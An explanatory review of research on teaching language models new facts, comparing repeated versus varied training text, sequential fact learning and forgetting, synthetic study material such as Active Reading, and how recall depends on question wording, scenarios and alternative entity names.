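The test questions were new to the model and came in five types. Recall and paraphrase questions asked it to state the fact, as in "What happens to Zorvathine below −10 °C?" The other three types asked it to use the fact. An application question asked how to turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid. A composition question required combining the fact with other knowledge, as in the earlier liquid nitrogen example, and a counterfactual question asked how Zorvathine differs from an ordinary metal.

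Repetition was enough for high accuracy on recall and paraphrase questions. Variety helped mainly with questions that required the model to use the fact. With repetition, lenient accuracy (which gives credit for just stating the fact) was 26 to 28 percentage points above strict accuracy, compared with 3 to 4 points with varied examples. The result was similar for both model sizes, and for the smaller model it held with both full and low-rank fine-tuning.

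More repetition did not close the gap. When O'Neill and colleagues increased repetition from 24 steps to 192, accuracy on recall and paraphrase questions stayed high, but accuracy on the other types did not consistently improve. They ran this control only once.

Varied examples might also have helped because some of them spelled out conclusions similar to those in the test. To check this, the researchers trained the model on 24 prompts that only asked for the fact or restated it. After 192 steps, the gap was 5.4 points with these prompts and 27.4 with repetition. Rewording the fact was therefore enough to help the model use it, even without worked examples.

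The Qwen3 models reached high accuracy after repetition, whereas in Jang and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on one sentence about each fictional capital failed completely on a list prompt. The difference may be explained by the Qwen3 models' training, which consisted of prompts with answers, and by the fact that they could already answer questions. Their test was also easier because they learned only one fact about Zorvathine and could answer any recall or paraphrase question correctly by repeating it whenever the name appeared.

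This habit would also explain the large gap between lenient and strict accuracy. Teaching the model two facts about the same metal, such as its melting behaviour and its colour, would test whether it can choose the right one after repetition alone.

### Writing one fact after another

O'Neill and colleagues also taught the four-billion-parameter model twenty facts one at a time, building each update into the weights before starting the next. After the twentieth, they tested the model on the first nineteen, using strict grading and every question type except counterfactual. Accuracy was 1% when all the facts had been taught by repetition and 46% when all had been taught with varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

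This difference could mean that varied text stores a fact more securely, or that it does less harm to facts already stored. To find out, the researchers taught the model one fact followed by ten others, and set the variety of the training text separately for the first fact and the later ten. They repeated this with 24 first facts. The table gives strict accuracy on the first fact after the model was taught the other ten.

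| Training text for the first fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varying the text for the later facts raised accuracy by 37.6 points on average, while varying the text for the first fact had no clear effect. So in this experiment, varied text about a fact mainly helped the model recall other facts. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, varied text about celebrities also helped the model recall facts about other people, but it seemed to do so by changing how the model stored those facts, whereas here it seems to have reduced the damage to facts already in the weights.

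In 54 cases, the model trained by repetition could no longer answer any question about an earlier fact. About 69% of its wrong answers in these cases contained material from a fact it had learned later. Repeating one statement may therefore teach the model to produce that statement even when asked about something else. Wu and colleagues saw a milder form of this when their model responded to small talk with memorised answers.

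Some trace of the forgotten facts remained. Teaching the model a fact raises the log-probability it gives to a standard statement of that fact. In the same 54 cases, a median of 69% of that increase remained after the model had been taught all twenty facts. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the model had lost access to the facts rather than erased them, though they did not show that it could still recover the answers.

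Smaller weight changes, rather than variety itself, may have protected the earlier facts. Training on one repeated sentence changes the weights more than training on 24 different examples for the same number of steps, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this difference. To test whether variety has an effect of its own, they could lower the learning rate for repetition until both methods change the weights by the same amount.

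One experiment tested whether successive updates interfere because they use the same directions in the model's weight space. Forcing the updates to overlap less barely affected accuracy on application and composition questions, which was 46.7% with this constraint and 44.4% without it.

The training method also mattered. In distillation, the model learns to imitate a teacher, here a copy of itself with the fact in its prompt. Using the same 24 prompts, the model retained 13% accuracy on earlier facts when it learned from answers the teacher had written, and 27% to 31% when it wrote its own answers and imitated the teacher's probabilities. Training directly on the varied examples gave 46%, so varied prompts alone did not provide the full benefit.

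Even with varied examples, learning twenty facts in sequence lowered the model's score on a small set of unrelated tasks from 81.0% to 62.3%.

### Outlines and full documents

Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared short, clear statements with longer documents as ways to teach a model new facts. They used FictionalQA, a dataset about 100 invented events. For each event, GPT-4o wrote a structured outline that listed people, places and other details, then used it to write documents in five styles: news, social media, encyclopedia, corporate and blog. The researchers trained Llama and Gemma models on batches made up of 5% this material and 95% ordinary web text, then asked them multiple-choice questions about the events.

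The models memorised the outlines almost immediately, but training on outlines improved their answers the least. Training on the documents improved them more. Leaving out all the news articles or all the blog posts made little difference, so the benefit did not depend on one particular style.

Fact learning and verbatim memorisation also followed different courses. Early in training on the documents, the model became better at predicting other documents about the same events. With more repetition, it began to reproduce its training documents word for word, and its predictions for the other documents got worse. The early improvement was almost absent when the model trained on the outlines, and absent when the fictional material made up half or all of each batch. Mixing ordinary text with the new material may therefore help prevent the model from merely memorising it.

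The comparison does not isolate variety, because the number of texts and the amount of repetition also changed. There were far fewer outlines than documents, so with a fixed 5% share of each batch, the model saw each outline many more times.

A larger problem is that the models also improved on questions about events absent from their training data. In one test, Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on documents covering two thirds of the events.

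| Questions about | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% |
| Other events | 30.5% | 43.4% |

Accuracy rose by 13.4 points for events included in training and 12.9 points for events left out of it, so almost all of the improvement must have come from something other than the specific facts, such as learning what answers in these invented stories tend to look like. Some wrong options were also easy to rule out. Training on documents about all the events improved the answers somewhat more, so the models probably learned some facts, but their scores are a poor measure of how many.

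### From paraphrases to study material

Early work on teaching pretrained models new facts relied mainly on paraphrases. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, tested three seven-billion-parameter models on news events that happened after their original training. Mistral's accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 48.1% before fine-tuning, 50.4% after fine-tuning on the original articles, and 58.8% after adding paraphrases. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 35.3% to 21.9% with the original articles alone but rose to 39.2% with paraphrases.

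All three models improved with each increase in the number of paraphrases, up to ten. But more paraphrases also meant more exposures to each fact, and the researchers described the benefit as repetition. Fine-tuning was still much less accurate than retrieval, which finds relevant passages and puts them in the prompt. With retrieval and no fine-tuning, Mistral answered 87.5% of the questions correctly.

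In *Latent Paraphrasing*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2024) added noise to the model's early layers instead of paraphrasing the new text. They first trained the noise on paraphrases of other text, so that it would change the model's internal vectors roughly as rewording does. On question-answering tests, this worked better than fine-tuning on paraphrases, and combining the two worked better still. Varying the internal vectors may therefore provide some of the benefit of rewording, even when the words stay the same.

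More recent methods produce more varied text. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) introduced Active Reading, in which a model first generates ways to study a document, such as putting events on a timeline, linking new facts to familiar ones, or quizzing itself. The model then applies each one to produce new training text. The researchers compared this with simpler methods by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B for 20,000 steps with each. Each method that generated new text produced about four billion words.

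| Training text | Obscure facts from Wikipedia | Questions on company filings |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, aimed at the test | 66.3% | 25.2% |

On the Wikipedia questions, Active Reading matched the 65.9% that the original model reached with the relevant documents in its prompt. Training length was the same for every method, so it does not explain the differences. But the methods may differ in how often they mention the facts in the test. In the version aimed at the test, the model first generated likely questions, so the text it then wrote could give more space to details that a quiz might ask about.

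As the amount of text grew, paraphrasing soon stopped helping. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model can reword a document in only a limited number of ways. A thousand paraphrases may therefore contain far fewer than a thousand distinct templates, so counting paraphrases can greatly overstate context diversity.

Other text in the training mixture also mattered. When the researchers added four or sixteen times as many Wikipedia articles, the model recalled fewer of the tested facts. They restored the original accuracy by raising the learning rate and adding more ordinary pretraining text, without training longer on the articles needed for the test. This fits the earlier evidence that general text can reduce overfitting to the documents containing the new facts.

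### Mixing documents with questions

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on generated text about 265 fictional stories, varying the amount and kind of text, and tested it with multiple-choice questions. They generated the text in four ways: rephrasing the story, describing relationships between its characters and other entities, Active Reading, and writing questions with explained answers.

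Each method's gains shrank as the amount of text grew, up to 700 million tokens. Combining the three kinds of document was barely better than using Active Reading alone. Mixing Active Reading documents and questions in equal amounts worked much better. With this mix, accuracy kept rising by a similar amount each time the text doubled, and eventually reached 67.0%, slightly above retrieval.

Part of the benefit came from practice with questions in general. Adding questions about unrelated medical records to the documents about the stories worked better than using the documents alone. Questions about the stories worked better still, so they probably also taught the model facts. These results agree with the earlier ones on fictional capitals, where practice with requests helped much more than extra paraphrased statements. They also fit with the advantage of mixed training over two-stage training.

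Questions helped much more when each answer included a short explanation. The test also asked the model to explain its choice briefly, so the explanations may have taught the model a way of reaching the answer in addition to the facts.

Han and colleagues noticed that documents in different styles often covered the same topics. To broaden the coverage, they prompted the generating model to focus each document on a particular question about the story. Accuracy then rose faster as the amount of text grew. The question prompts make the text more varied, but they don't necessarily increase the number of templates for each fact. Some of the gain may come from the new documents including facts that the earlier ones left out.

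Larger models seem to need less generated text to match retrieval. According to curves fitted to the results, a model with 14 billion parameters would need about 102 times as much text as the original stories, and one with 1.7 billion would need about 813 times as much. Both figures are extrapolations, because the runs in this comparison stopped at 88 million tokens, or about 50 times the original text.

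Variety can also come from using several models to write the text. For the dataset in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), four models rewrote 178 clinical guidelines as paraphrases, encyclopedia-style articles and questions with answers. Using four models instead of one substantially improved the results. In the full dataset, each model wrote ten versions of a guideline for each kind of text. If each model also wrote a fixed number of versions in the comparison, using four models produced more text than using one, which could account for some of the improvement.

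These studies give good evidence that a pretrained model learns the contents of documents better from rewritten versions than from repeated copies. They are less informative about how many wordings each fact needs, because the researchers usually generate whole documents without counting how often each fact appears or in how many forms. The documents in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, which include advertisements and forum replies, are only about 20 tokens long, but even these may imply a fact instead of stating it.

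### How much wording matters in released models

Researchers can also ask existing models about real facts in different wordings. These tests show how much wording still matters after ordinary training on a huge amount of text. But they don't vary the training data, so they can't show whether varied text caused a model's successes or too little variety caused its failures. A fact that appears in many wordings usually also appears more often, and is more likely to appear in several languages or in practice questions.

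In Calderon and colleagues' study of 13 models, described at the start, even the best models failed to recall many facts that they could complete in the original Wikipedia passage. But rewording a question had little effect on overall accuracy. The researchers asked about each fact in two ways, one close to Wikipedia's wording and one in more natural language, and found no significant difference in 104 statistical comparisons between the two.

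This is evidence against the idea that models generally depend strongly on the exact wording of a question. But the models may not have answered both versions of each question equally well, because overall accuracy stays the same if rewording makes a model lose some facts and gain as many others. Both versions were also ordinary questions, which large chat models are trained extensively to answer, so the comparison provides little evidence about less familiar formats.

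Rare facts and reversed questions were harder. GPT-5 encoded 98.4% of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages in the study and 90.7% of those from the least visited fifth. The gap in recall was much larger. The next table shows how many of its encoded facts GPT-5 could recall, with and without thinking (reasoning before answering).

| Facts or questions | Without thinking | With thinking |
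|---|---|---|
| Facts from popular pages | 77.8% | 93.8% |
| Facts from rarely visited pages | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| Questions in the original direction | 83.0% | 95.0% |
| Reversed questions | 74.0% | 93.0% |

The first two rows count a fact as recalled only if the model can answer questions about it in both directions. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-5 got 90.7% right in the reversed direction and 86.0% in the forward direction, so it could often recognise an answer that it failed to produce. Recognising an answer among four options is easier than producing one, but that alone would not explain why the reversed direction went from being the harder one to the easier one.

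The results for rare facts could reflect either too few contexts or too few exposures. Page views show how many people read a page, but they don't directly measure how often or in how many ways the training text stated the page's facts.

Among models built for reasoning, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they encoded but could not recall directly, and a much smaller share of the facts they did not encode. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps models reach stored facts. This may be because the model writes down related information, which makes the context more like the text in which it learned the fact, but the study did not test this explanation.

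The newest models in the study were current in February 2026, so later ones may do better. The Gemma 3 family gives some idea of how they might improve. The share of facts that the model failed to encode fell from 85% in the version with one billion parameters to 23% in the version with 27 billion. As the models encoded more facts, recall failures made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

### Facts in a scenario

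Questions can also ask for a fact less directly. Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026), in *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, compared "Where is Germany's capital located?" with a short scenario in which an invented person arrives in Germany and heads for its political capital, which the model has to name. They tested 1,742 facts in five languages on nine open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters.

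Accuracy was usually lower in the scenarios, but the size of the drop depended on the model and the relation. The figures below are for English.

| Model and relation | Direct question | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, native language | 93.8% | 79.2% |
| Llama 8B, native language | 95.4% | 92.3% |
| Gemma 12B, capital | 92.6% | 80.4% |
| Llama 8B, continent | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Llama 8B, manufacturer | 71.4% | 77.1% |

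Larger Llama and Gemma models were generally less affected, but not for every relation. The largest Gemma model failed to name 43 of 336 capitals in the scenarios, although it had answered the direct questions correctly. For manufacturers, the scenario often helped, perhaps because it made clearer what kind of answer was needed.

The invented people's names did not cause the drop. Replacing the names with common real ones produced no consistent change, and in English a name's origin usually changed accuracy by about one point at most.

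A scenario changes more than the template around a fact, because the model also has to connect the person with the place and work out which relation the question is about. Some scenarios also add details that could change the answer. For example, "political capital" may suggest a different city from "capital" in a country that divides its government between cities. A lower score can therefore reflect a misunderstanding of the question as well as a failure of recall. Still, the results for the one-billion-parameter Llama model show that even common facts, such as the native languages of well-known people, are not equally available in every context.

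### Different names for the same thing

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, kept the wording of the question but changed the name of the person or thing it was about. They took alternative names from Wikipedia redirects, such as the one that sends readers from "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. Their dataset contains 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of names, and they tested 13 models on it.

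Changing the name in the question often changed whether the answer was correct. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Alternative names and abbreviations had the most effect, and spelling variants had the least. Initials such as "NYT" were especially difficult. Rewording the question left this pattern largely unchanged.

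Sometimes the less standard name worked better. Pythia-12B gave the wrong sport for José García Castro but the right one when asked about him by his football name, Pepillo II. The model had therefore stored the fact but could not retrieve it from the name used as his Wikipedia title.

These tests change the source of the fact rather than the template around it. A model may fail with an unfamiliar name because it cannot link the name to the person. Pythia-12B did only modestly well when Nishida and colleagues asked it whether two names referred to the same thing, though this did not explain why some kinds of name were harder than others. To prevent such failures, training text about a person would need to include their different names as well as varied sentences.

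For ten of the models, the researchers could also examine the pretraining text. They counted how often each name occurred and how often the person or thing occurred under any name, then compared both counts with accuracy. Because the two counts rise together, the researchers used partial correlations, which measure how accuracy relates to one count after removing the linear effect of the other.

For names that Wikipedia uses as article titles, accuracy had a partial correlation of about 0.10 to 0.20 with the total count, but only about −0.08 to 0.01 with the count for the title itself. For alternative names, both counts usually had small positive correlations with accuracy. Reading about a person under one name may therefore help a model answer questions that use another, which fits the idea that it can connect facts to a person across different wordings.

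The correlations are weak, and they do not show what caused the higher accuracy. The analysis also left out every name the researchers could not find in the training text. Most importantly, the counts measure how often a person or thing was mentioned, not how many different sentences stated the fact. Someone mentioned a thousand times may have had their birthplace stated once, or in a hundred different ways.
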